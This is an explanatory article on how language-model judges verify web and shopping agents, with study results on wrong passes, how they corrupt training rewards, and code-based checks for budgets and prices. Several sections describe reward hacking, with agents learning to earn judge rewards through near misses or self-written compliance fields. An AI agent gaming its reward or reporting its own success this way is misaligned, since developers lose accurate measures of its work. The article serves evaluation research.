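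The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and false positive rates, calculated from the published scores, from about 6% to 40%.

The table shows one of the methods, which comes from SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark. The judge receives all the screenshots, with marks where the agent tapped. Only the model changes from row to row.

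| Model | Accuracy | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.2% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 8% | 22% |

With the same instructions, one model passed five times as many failed results as another. Accuracy alone wouldn't show such differences, since Qwen passed nearly twice as many failed results as GLM even though their accuracy differed by about two percentage points. All five models are older than today's leading ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

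To find out why judges fail, Wang and colleagues selected the attempts on which at least four of five judging methods gave the wrong verdict when using the same model. They had adapted these five methods from earlier work, and they left out their own simple method. They made this selection for GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and assigned each wrong pass to one of three causes.

| Cause of the wrong pass | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
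|---|---|---|
| the result broke a constraint in the task | 5 | 27 |
| the agent finished only part of the task | 5 | 27 |
| the screen looked right but the result was wrong | 8 | 17 |
| total | 18 | 71 |

Broken constraints account for 28% of these wrong passes with GPT-5-mini and 38% with Qwen. Some attempts seem hard for any judge, since 17 of the 18 that misled the GPT-5-mini judges also misled the Qwen judges.

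The study doesn't report how many of the 439 failures broke a constraint, so these percentages aren't false positive rates. The 27 Qwen cases make up about 6% of all the failures, but the Qwen judges would have missed nearly all the constraint violations if there were 30, and relatively few if there were 200. The count leaves out constraint errors that misled three or fewer of the five methods.

Fixed numeric limits may account for few of the cases. The researchers' definition of a broken constraint includes terms such as "nearest" and "cheapest" as well as specific dates and quantities. In their worked example, the agent was asked for the nearest parking lot and opened one of the results on Google Maps. The judges accepted that result without checking the distances.

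One task asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London. The judges saw a results page with the right cities and date and passed the attempt, although the agent had never identified the cheapest flight. Wang and colleagues attributed this error to a screen that looked right, but it could just as easily count as a missed constraint. Two people who independently sorted a sample of 30 errors agreed on 29, and their one disagreement was between these same two causes. The count of 27 therefore depends a little on how the researchers separated them.

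Checking "nearest" or "cheapest" takes more comparisons than checking "under $100". To confirm that a parking lot is the nearest, a judge has to compare it with every other lot, including any that the agent never displayed. To check a fixed limit, it only has to compare one value from the page with one from the request. Judges might therefore do better with fixed limits than these examples suggest. But the parking-lot judges never looked at the distances, so the difficulty of the comparison didn't cause their mistake. A judge that skips the check would pass an over-budget item just as easily.

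### Shopping judges that work from a list of requirements

The most reassuring evidence comes from *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), which gave agents 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products. The agent searches the catalog, reads reviews, looks up the shopper's profile, asks questions and then recommends one product. Each task has a target product and about ten requirements, which can include a minimum average rating or a budget that applies after a voucher.

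An agent succeeds if it recommends the target product. If it recommends another product, a judge running on Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether that product meets every requirement. The judge had little influence on the overall scores, because 1,755 of the 1,838 successful recommendations were the target and only 83 were alternatives the judge had accepted.

Du and colleagues audited all 17 accepted alternatives from one agent running on GPT-5.4. They rechecked 161 requirements against the catalog and reviews and found that every product complied. In four cases the catalog entry was misleading. For example, it listed a large Canon camera as "Compact", and the judge correctly relied on better evidence elsewhere in the listing.

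Seventeen products are too few to show that wrong passes are very rare. If a share p of all accepted alternatives were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 17 would be

(1 − p)¹⁷.

If about 16% of the accepted alternatives were wrong, an audit of this size would still find no errors 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out a share much above 16% at 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish between 10% and zero.

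That 16% is an upper limit on the share of accepted products that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong products that the judge accepts, and it could be much lower. The published scores imply that the GPT-5.4 agent recommended about 364 products other than the target, and that the judge rejected about 347 of them. If those 347 were wrong, and the audit of the 17 accepted products was correct, the judge accepted no wrong products, and its false positive rate would be below 1% at the same level of confidence.

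This is much better than the rates for judges of web agents, but the judge also had an easier job. A program had already set the exact value for each requirement, so the judge didn't have to extract a limit from the user's words. It also didn't have to read prices off screenshots, because the agent worked through a catalog interface instead of a browser.

The published scores suggest that the GPT-5.4 agent's failed recommendations each broke between three and four requirements on average. The judge would have to miss every violation to pass one of these products. Du and colleagues don't say how many of the 161 audited requirements were numeric, so the audit can't show how well the judge handled ratings and budgets.

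In *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on individual requirements and got a less favorable result. Shopping experts helped them write difficult requests for real products sold on the open web. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge used Google Search to check whether each recommended product met each requirement. It agreed with people on 81% of the requirements and 84% of the questions as a whole.

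Agreement was higher on whole questions because a judge that misses one violation can still reject the product for another. The 81% covers all kinds of requirements, and we can't tell from it whether the judge was usually too lenient or too strict.

A rough calculation suggests that judges are more likely to pass near misses than products that break several requirements. Suppose a judge overlooks 19% of violations and its mistakes are independent. It would miss all the violations in a product that breaks three requirements only 0.7% of the time (0.19³), but it would miss a single violation, such as a price over the limit, 19% of the time. The true figure for prices could be higher or lower, because an agreement rate doesn't separate missed violations from mistaken objections, and a price may be easier to check than a requirement such as "suitable for elderly use".

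## What a wrong pass does when the verdict is the training reward

When a judge wrongly passes an attempt in a benchmark, the agent's score is too high. In training, the same mistake can teach the agent to repeat the failure. Developers train on verdicts in two main ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they collect many attempts, keep those that the judge passes, and adjust a model's weights so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated agent and more tasks.

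In *Weblica* (2026), a GPT-4o judge selected 51,700 attempts for fine-tuning and also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The judge agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of its passes were wrong.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 in both roles to train small web agents on live websites. For fine-tuning, they had a larger model attempt each task four times and kept the shortest attempt that the judge passed. Choosing the shortest could favor wrong passes, because an agent that puts the hiking boots in the cart without noticing that they cost $104.99 in size 10 takes fewer steps than one that notices and looks for another pair.

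### How many of the kept attempts really succeeded

For fine-tuning, the judge's precision matters most. Let s be the agent's true success rate, f the judge's false positive rate and m its false negative rate. The judge correctly passes a share s(1 − m) of all attempts and wrongly passes a share (1 − s)f, so

precision = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f].

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 200. Rosset and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.22 and a false negative rate of 0.33 for WebJudge. A judge with those rates would pass 134 successes and 176 failures. Its precision would be about 43%, so a model fine-tuned on the passed attempts would be trained on more failures than successes. The Universal Verifier had rates of 0.01 and 0.32 on the attempts used to measure WebJudge. A judge with those rates would pass 136 successes and 8 failures, for a precision of about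 94%.

The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger agents. The middle row uses the Universal Verifier's rates on the second set of attempts, which are probably more realistic for new tasks.

| Judge's error rates | Agent succeeds 5% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.22, m = 0.33 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| f = 0.08, m = 0.31 | 31% | 68% | 90% |
| f = 0.01, m = 0.32 | 78% | 94% | 99% |

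When an agent fails most of its tasks, reducing false positives raises precision far more than reducing false negatives does. In the earlier example, halving the false positive rate raises precision from 43% to 60%, while halving the false negative rate raises it only to 49%.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports a real case close to that example. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, a judge had a false positive rate of 24.8% and a precision of 42.9%. The paper's published scores imply that about 24% of the attempts had succeeded. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks where about 46% of attempts had succeeded, precision was 79.3%. The agents' higher success rate accounts for most of the difference in precision, though the judge also made fewer errors on AndroidWorld. If 46% of the ScienceBoard attempts had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 67%.

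Lù and colleagues warn that an agent fine-tuned on attempts selected by a judge with low precision will learn to produce incorrect ones on a substantial share of tasks. Imperfect filtering can still be useful. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6.9% improvement on AndroidWorld after fine-tuning on attempts filtered by its judge. Many steps in a failed attempt may be sound. An agent that imitates the boots purchase would practice searching, opening a product page and choosing a size, but also ignoring the new price.

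### One update from eight attempts

Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well as the passes. Yang and colleagues use a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If an attempt receives reward R, its advantage is

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the agent's choices in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

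Suppose an agent tries to buy the hiking boots eight times and fails every time. In seven attempts it runs out of steps, sometimes because it rejected an over-budget pair and went back to search. In the eighth it puts the $104.99 boots in the cart and the judge wrongly passes the attempt, so that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.

1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125.
2. The population standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331.
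3. The over-budget purchase gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65.
4. Each of the other attempts gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38.

Yang and colleagues apply an attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote during it. The +2.65 therefore reinforces the sensible search and the decision to accept the higher price equally. The −0.38 penalizes everything in the other attempts, including the decision to reject a pair that cost too much.

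With a correct verdict, all eight rewards would have been zero. Yang and colleagues discard groups whose rewards are all the same, because such groups give no reason to prefer one attempt over another. The wrong pass keeps this group in training, where it rewards going over budget.

The advantage is largest when passes are rare. If k of the eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √((8 − k)/k), which is 2.65 for one pass, 1.73 for two and 1 for four. If the group had also contained one purchase within budget, both purchases would have received +1.73, and the update would not have favored one over the other.

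A wrong rejection usually does less harm in a group like this. If only one attempt succeeds and the judge rejects it, all the rewards are zero and the group adds nothing to training. But if four attempts succeed and the judge rejects one of them, that success gets −0.77, the same as the real failures. *ZeroGUI* (2025) reports that false positives had more impact than false negatives in its training experiments. The paper says this is likely because a positive reward points to specific behavior to repeat, while a negative one gives less guidance. Li and colleagues likewise argue that once a judge recognizes enough of the real successes, raising its precision improves training even if it wrongly rejects a few more.

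One wrong pass is unlikely to change an agent much, because Yang and colleagues limit how much an update can change the probability of any token. Repeated wrong passes are more serious. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) explains that once an attempt scores too high, training keeps reinforcing the behavior in it.

### When near misses become more common

If a judge made mistakes at random, training could still move in the right direction. Suppose it passes every kind of failure at the same rate f and rejects every kind of success at the same rate m. For behavior that succeeds with probability s, the average reward is

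f + (1 − f − m)s.

With the WebJudge rates above, the expected reward is 0.22 + 0.45s. The agent still gets more reward by succeeding more often, although the errors weaken the signal.

Errors about numbers probably aren't random in this way, because a pair of boots slightly over budget looks much more like a success than an empty cart does. The following invented figures illustrate the consequences.

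| Result | Average reward from the judge |
|---|---|
| a failure that isn't a near miss | 0.06 |
| a near miss | 0.60 |
| a real success | 0.67 |

An agent gains 0.54 in reward by moving from an obvious failure to a near miss, but only 0.07 more by meeting the limit. It may do better by stopping at a near miss. Suppose it has found the $104.99 boots and can either buy them or keep looking, at the risk of finishing with nothing. If it would find a suitable pair with probability q, its average reward for continuing to look is 0.67q + 0.06(1 − q). That exceeds the 0.60 for buying the boots only if q is above about 89%. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to buy the boots unless it was very likely to find a pair within budget.

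As agents learn this, near misses make up more of their failures and the judge's overall false positive rate rises, even though the judge hasn't changed. If a share x of failures are near misses, that rate is 0.60x + 0.06(1 − x).

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| near misses as a share of failures | 30% | 60% |
| judge's false positive rate | 22% | 38% |
| agent's true success rate | 20% | 20% |
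| attempts that the judge passes | 31% | 44% |
| precision | 43% | 30% |

The agent's average reward rises from 0.31 to 0.44 although it succeeds no more often than before. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was working. Near misses could also become more common without any flaw in the reward, because an improving agent stops making obvious mistakes before subtler ones.

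*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern. The paper describes a way to correct rewards using error rates measured on a separate set of attempts, and warns that those rates may shift as the agent improves and visits different screens. Success rates rose on all three desktop benchmarks after correction, with the largest rise from 35.7% to 44.2%. But a correction based only on overall error rates can't separate a near miss from a success once the judge has passed both, so the $104.99 boots would still get the same reward as a pair within budget.

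### Evidence from training runs

Existing training experiments show that an agent's reward can rise much faster than its real performance. But they compare judges across whole tasks, so they can't confirm the figures for near misses.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this during training. They used GRPO with groups of eight attempts to train the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks in the Chrome browser, presentation software and an operating system. A judge supplied the reward for each attempt, and the benchmark's own rules checked the same attempt separately. The table gives averages over the three kinds of task. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rules' pass rate.

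| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rules' pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules when training began. After 75 training steps it was much more lenient, and its pass rate had risen about six times as much as the pass rate under the rules. By then, at least 17.7% of all attempts passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. That figure is the difference between the two pass rates, so the true share is higher if any attempts passed only the rules.

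Some of those passes may have been correct. When people re-examined 71 attempts on which the rules disagreed with a different judge, they sided with the judge in 48. Still, mistakes in the rules would more easily explain a steady gap than one that grew by 25 points. The comparison also favors SeekJudge, the researchers' own system. Before training began, they had fitted its scoring to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts at tasks from the same three areas.

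On separate test tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 25.1% of the time after training with CUAJudge and 30.2% after training with the rules. A second model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, did slightly better after training with CUAJudge (24.5%) than with the rules (22.9%). An unreliable reward therefore doesn't always produce a worse agent than the alternative, especially when the alternative has its own faults.

Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence for web agents. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training but succeeded much less often when tested on Online-Mind2Web. They call this reward hacking, meaning that an agent learns to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

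With better judges, training on verdicts clearly helped. On DeepShop, a collection of shopping tasks with several product requirements, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 48.7% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 64.0% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and to 68.7% with a small judge trained to imitate GPT-4.1. Scores on such live-web tasks can also depend on a judge, as Online-Mind2Web's do. If the testing judge overlooked the same over-budget purchases as the training judge, the test score would rise along with the reward.

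Experiments with phone agents suggest the same effect. *GSAR* (2026) compares its own reward with one from StepCritic, a judge that rarely rejected correct work but often accepted mistakes. StepCritic's rewards were too optimistic during training, and the resulting agents were less stable and less reliable.

The BlueLM-GUI developers originally let an attempt pass if it met any one of several conditions. They later required it to meet every condition on a list, tied each condition to a screenshot, and had the judge assess every attempt five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. Because they changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change helped. Requiring every condition would stop the boots from passing just because they are waterproof. Repeated judging reduces random variation, but it can't fix an error that the judge makes every time, such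 as taking the "from $94.99" price for the price in size 10.

Some developers retrain the judge as the agent changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system, WebRL, that trains its reward model on attempts by the current agent. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* describes a method that trains the agent and judge together and bases an attempt's reward on the lowest score of any step, or a smoothed version of it. One bad step, such as accepting a price over the limit, can then outweigh many good ones if the judge detects it. Keeping judges reliable through long training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

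### Workflows saved from failed attempts

A wrong pass can also influence later attempts without any training. Some agents save written advice from earlier tasks and add it to their instructions when a similar task comes up. The model's weights stay the same, so developers can undo the effect by deleting the text.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tests one such system, Agent Workflow Memory. After each task, a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the judge passes the attempt, a language model turns it into a general procedure, or workflow, for later use. Nothing else checks whether the procedure works.

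On WebArena's shopping tasks, 49.5% of the workflows written with Gemini 3 Flash and 52.3% of those written with GPT-5.4-mini came from attempts that the benchmark's rules classed as failures. The true shares may be lower, since Lù and colleagues found that such rules reject many real successes. Hajimiri and colleagues say the judge lacked the evidence it needed. It received the agent's own account and sometimes the final page, but not the intermediate pages, where a price might have appeared.

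In one failure, the task was to buy the highest-rated ceiling light "within a budget above $1000", so the limit was a minimum. The agent retrieved a workflow for buying the highest-rated product, whose steps were to sort the products and click the top result. The workflow had no step for checking the budget or handling tied ratings, and the agent bought the wrong light. Without the workflow, an agent using the same model checked both the rating and the price and chose correctly.

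This workflow may have come from a correct pass on an earlier task that had no budget, where sorting and taking the top result was a valid solution. In that case, the workflow was too general for the new task. A judge that checks only whether an attempt succeeded can't rule out such a workflow.

The wider results fit the idea that bad workflows do harm. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's success rates with and without the memory, both with a maximum of ten steps.

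| WebArena tasks | Workflows from failed attempts | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| shopping | 49.5% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| shop administration | 42.1% | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| discussion forum | 10.9% | 45.3% | 47.5% |

The memory helped only on the forum tasks, where far fewer workflows came from failures. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the improvement. But three groups of tasks are too few to establish a cause, and the differences on the administration and forum tasks are about the same size as the variation between repeated runs. Even a workflow from a real success can distract an agent if it is vague or doesn't fit the new task.

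## Letting code make the comparison

Only the first two of the five steps in checking a number need a language model. The model identifies the user's limit and finds the matching value on the page. An ordinary program can then convert the units, compare the two numbers and combine the results.

In this arrangement, the model fills in a record for each numeric constraint instead of writing a verdict on it. It fills in the limit first, taking it from the request before it sees the attempt. A correct set of records for the hiking boots looks like this:

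| Field | Price | Rating | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| operator and limit | < 100 | ≥ 4.5 | 9 to 10.5, inclusive |
| unit of the limit | US dollars | stars out of 5 | US size |
| value found | 104.99 | 4.4 | 10 |
| unit of the value | US dollars | stars out of 5 | US size |
| what the value describes | these boots in size 10 | average for these boots | pair in the cart |
| supporting screenshot | 6 | 6 | 7 |

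A page can show several candidate values, so the model may supply more than one reading for each constraint. The program applies the same rules to all of them.

To check one numeric constraint, the code keeps only the readings that are exact, cite a screenshot and describe the item in the cart. It then converts them to the unit of the limit. If no reading is left or a conversion is unknown, it returns "not established". Otherwise it compares each reading with the limit and returns "met" if all of them satisfy it, "broken" if none do, and "not established" if only some do.

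COMBINE the results for all requirements:
    if any is "broken":          return "fail"
    if any is "not established": return "not established"
    otherwise:                   return "pass"
```

If the model extracts both prices from the boots attempt and labels them correctly, the program discards $94.99 because it is the lowest price in any size, finds that 104.99 < 100 is false, and returns "broken". It also discards the drawing of four and a half stars, because the shop rounded it, and finds that 4.4 ≥ 4.5 is false. The attempt fails even if the boots meet every other requirement.

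The program returns a third result, "not established", when the screenshots don't show whether the price is within the limit. This happens if the agent never displayed the price in size 10, which leaves no usable reading, or if two screenshots show $98 and $104.99 for size 10, which fall on opposite sides of the limit. Readings of $104.99 and $109 also conflict, but both break the limit, so the program can return "broken" without knowing which is current.

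Developers can then look for more evidence on an unsettled attempt, ask a person, or leave the attempt out of the training data. If they count it as a pass, they repeat a weakness of the WebVoyager judge, which can accept a price that no screenshot shows.

Many programming languages store decimals in a binary form in which 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program comparing prices could reject a total exactly at the user's maximum. Storing prices as whole cents avoids this.

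### Errors that a program can and can't prevent

The program prevents errors in arithmetic and consistency. It would convert the earlier 22-inch limit exactly and reject the 57 cm suitcase. It also can't record a violation and then pass the attempt anyway, as some strong models did with Yang and Wang's impossible beams. When no fixed conversion exists, as with some clothing sizes, the program needs the brand's chart or must return "not established".

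But the program can't check whether the model read the right number. The table shows the program's result for the $104.99 boots under four extractions.

| Prices the model extracts | Result for "under $100" |
|---|---|
| $104.99, labeled as size 10 | broken |
| $94.99, labeled as the lowest price in any size | not established |
| $94.99 and $104.99, both labeled as size 10 | not established |
| $94.99, labeled as size 10 | met (a wrong pass) |

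A second check could search the page text for the extracted price, which would catch a number the model invented. It wouldn't catch the error in the last row, because "from $94.99" appears in the listing.

These benefits and limits follow from how the check works. None of the three systems described next was tested for them by running the same judge on near misses with and without a program, but the systems do show how researchers have divided the work and what that division requires.

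### A program for the budget, a model for the basket

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, come closest to the procedure above. Their 291 tasks ask an agent to put together a basket, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. The agent has a budget in yuan and five or six coupons, and shops in a fixed copy of a product catalog. The evaluation works in four steps:

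1. GPT-5.5 reads the agent's final answer and copies out the product codes, quantities and coupons. Its instructions forbid it to correct the answer or add codes that don't appear there.
2. A program looks up each product's price and calculates the final payment, including delivery.
3. The program compares the payment with the budget. It also checks that the coupons are valid and that no other combination would have cost less.
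4. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the basket suits the request. Its instructions tell it not to judge the budget or the coupons.

The model never has to read a price, so it can't confuse a "from" price with the real one. It can still copy the wrong product code or quantity. For instance, the extractor records a quantity of 1 when the answer doesn't state one. If the intended quantity was three, the total could then be too low.

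A model could also easily get the calculation wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the products cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes off 20 yuan and another takes off 10%, and the rules apply the fixed discount first. That leaves 130 yuan, then 117, and a delivery fee of 5 yuan brings the payment to 122. Applying the percentage first gives 135, then 115, and a payment of 120 with delivery. If the user had set a maximum of 120 yuan, a judge that used the wrong order would pass a result that should fail.

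A model may make more mistakes when it does such sums itself. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the tested agents, used a calculator tool an average of 4.21 times per task in its ordinary mode, but only 1.19 times when it reasoned at length first. In the reasoning mode it made more calculation errors, and the share of its baskets within budget fell from 74.6% to 63.2%. That mode also changed other behavior, so the reduced calculator use may not explain the whole drop.

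The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, met the budget in 86.3% of tasks and chose a suitable basket in 83.8%. It passed every check, including those on presentation and reported amounts, in only 61.2%.

Li and colleagues tested the model-based part of the evaluation against 700 human decisions on 30 answers from one agent. Gemini agreed with 97.6% of the decisions. But most were passes, and the published scores imply that people found 38 failures and that Gemini missed 7 of them, or 18%.

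The judge did better when it compared the amounts in an answer with the program's figures. It agreed with the human reviewers on 113 of 114 such decisions and caught all six failures. Six failures is a small sample, but the result suggests that a strong model can compare prices well once a program has supplied the right ones. The reviewers didn't check the extraction step, so its error rate is unknown.

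Each evaluation takes four model calls, one for extraction and three to judge suitability, presentation and reported amounts. The catalog is the larger requirement, because a judge on a live website usually has no product code to look up in the shop's records.

### Checking a cart against recorded state

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) goes further by logging every action the agent takes in a simulated shop. A language model plays a customer who wants a particular set of products, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Afterwards, a program replays the successful changes to reconstruct the cart and compares it with the customer's list.

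The same records let the program check what the agent told the customer. A model extracts each factual claim and sorts it by type. The program checks claims about prices, stock levels and cart totals against the catalog and the reconstructed cart. Only claims about a product's features go to a model judge.

The researchers also worked out what an evaluator could verify with less evidence. These are three of their ten questions.

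| Question | Final cart and target list | Conversation and tool results | Complete shop state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart match the customer's list? | program can verify | can only infer | program can verify |
| Is a stated price, stock level or total correct? | no evidence | can only infer | model extracts, program verifies |
| Does the product have the stated feature? | no evidence | can only infer | model judges from the catalog |

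A web agent's judge usually works under conditions like those in the middle column. Adding a program to such a judge makes the comparison exact, but the evidence could still be incomplete.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight agents built on open models with 20 to 35 billion parameters, in 160 trials each. In the general shopping trials, the agents produced exactly the right cart 30% to 57% of the time. The rate of wrong numeric claims ranged from 1.1% to 4.5%, and the rate of unsupported feature claims from 5.0% to 25.2%. Two agents described features wrongly about four times as often as the other six, but their numeric claims were no worse than usual, a difference that a single honesty score would have hidden.

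According to the cart records, the agent running on Qwen3.5-35B put all the wanted items in the cart more often than any other agent, in 66% of trials, but it also added things the customer hadn't asked for. Those extras could push an order over budget, and a judge that looked only for the requested items would miss the added cost.

Most of the work in this approach comes before the conversation starts, when developers have to build the shop and fix the customer's list. Because the list is fixed, the method can't handle a customer who would accept several different products. Running it also requires a strong model to play the customer throughout. The feature judgments remain uncertain because the researchers didn't compare their model judges with human labels.

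### Gathering evidence before deciding

*VeriCUA* describes a verifier that looks for missing evidence instead of judging only what it receives. It first inspects the application or recording, then lists the requirements and chooses checks for each one. It might enlarge part of a screenshot, read an accessibility tree, or open a file on the machine the agent used. It then marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

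Under the rules for these labels, the verifier can use an agent's own claim to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. To mark a requirement as unmet, it needs refuting evidence from at least two separate checks. The verifier abstains when it can inspect the machine directly, an essential requirement is still unknown, and none is unmet.

The table compares it with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and with a program that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

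| Tasks | Judge: failures passed | Model-written program: failures passed | *VeriCUA*: failures passed | *VeriCUA*: attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The comparison counts abstentions as failures, which makes a low false positive rate easier to achieve. On AndroidWorld, though, the verifier also recognized 87.9% of the real successes, more than either alternative. On ScienceBoard, its caution led it to miss some successes. It recognized 60.0% of them, the same as the judge but fewer than the model-written program's 72.5%.

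Checks written as code can still be unreliable. On AndroidWorld, the model-written programs accepted slightly more failed runs than the judge did. *VeriCUA* points out that a model that hasn't first inspected the application can write a program that looks for data in the wrong place. The program then runs correctly on the wrong information, as happens when the "from" price is extracted.

Judging a recording is harder, because the verifier can't go back to the website. In one shoe search, the accessibility tree listed prices above the user's limit, although the last screenshot showed cheap shoes and seemed to support a pass. The tree also showed that the agent had run a keyword search instead of opening the requested category. Other recordings lack the decisive evidence. In 23% of the WebArena recordings, the verifier fell back on a one-pass judgment it had made at the start. Its accuracy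 there was 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best simpler judge. A developer who wants to know when a price is unsupported would have to keep the "unknown" label instead of replacing it with that first judgment.

The extra checking takes more tokens and time. In phone tasks, one verification used about 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a model-written program. For a WebArena recording, it used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens, while three simpler judges together used at most 61,000. Running an ordinary extraction first, and searching further only when the program returns "not established", could reduce both.

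### Deciding what goes to code

All these designs assume that someone has already separated the conditions a program can check from those that need judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make that separation themselves. A model can mistakenly send a matter of judgment to code, so that a program approves something it never assessed. It can also send a mechanical condition to a judge, which adds an unnecessary model call and, if the condition is a budget limit, brings back the risk of a faulty comparison.

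Rhodes gave four models 832 conditions drawn from regulations, rules for a deployed credit agent, an artificial test set and two collections of clear cases. Each model labeled every condition as suitable for code or in need of judgment. Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulations.

The table shows where they went wrong. Some of the figures for regulations are calculated from the published precision and coverage.

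| Model | Regulations: judgment sent to code | Regulations: mechanical conditions sent to a judge | Credit agent's rules: judgment sent to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a developer couldn't have picked a safe model in advance. The last column covers only 24 conditions, and a model assigned the reference labels for the regulations. The four models are now old. Extra reasoning didn't help in the one case Rhodes tried, where a small reasoning model sent 92% of the judgment conditions in the credit agent's rules to code.

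An explicit limit such as "under $100" looks more like the clear cases than a regulation. Routing is harder when a request mixes the two kinds of condition. "Affordable boots" contains no limit, so a program could check it only against a threshold the model made up. "At least 50 good reviews" contains a number, but someone has to decide which reviews are good before a program can count them.

Accepting only unanimous answers from four models helped on regulations, where 97.0% of the conditions that all four sent to code belonged there, but the method found only about a fifth of the suitable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, precision fell to 82.9%, not far above the 67.1% that would result from sending every rule to code.

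Rhodes therefore added tests of the check itself, in a procedure called COVER. A model fills named slots from a record of the agent's actions, and code evaluates a rule over those slots. The procedure accepts the rule only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't just hand the whole question back to the model as a single slot.
- It relies on information that the agent can't write itself.
- Its result changes when someone changes a relevant value.
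- Its result stays the same when someone rewords the record without changing its meaning.

The second condition matters for shopping agents too. One of the credit agent's rules concerned a field named "customer_consent_logged". A program could easily read that field, but the agent filled it in, so the check would only show what the agent had reported. The same would be true if a shopping agent wrote "within_budget: true" in a note.

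Of the 73 credit rules, COVER accepted 20, including 3 that needed judgment. Unanimity accepted 41, including 7 that needed judgment. COVER's precision was only slightly higher (85.0% versus 82.9%), and it replaced about half as many model calls.

Rhodes also tried extracting each slot five times, reasoning that unstable readings would reveal hidden judgments. Stability distinguished the two kinds of condition no better than chance, because the model usually gave the same answer every time even when it was making a judgment. Repeated extraction, like repeated judging, therefore can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

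Developers of shopping judges have an easier task than a bank that must apply thousands of outside rules, because the same few quantities keep coming up, such as prices, ratings, sizes, dates and counts. They can decide once that code will compare these quantities whenever the user states a number, and that a model will handle the rest.

### When strict rules reject good results

Code checks can also miss many real successes. The official benchmark rules that Lù and colleagues examined had a precision of 83.8%, well above that of any model judge they tested, but for every 100 real successes, the rules passed only 56, along with about 11 failures. The best judge passed 83 successes and about 36 failures.

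The rules missed so many successes partly because they required exact wording. For example, a hypothetical rule that checks for the answer "$94.99" would reject "The boots cost 94.99 dollars". It would also reject a different pair at $89, even if the user had asked only for waterproof boots under $100.

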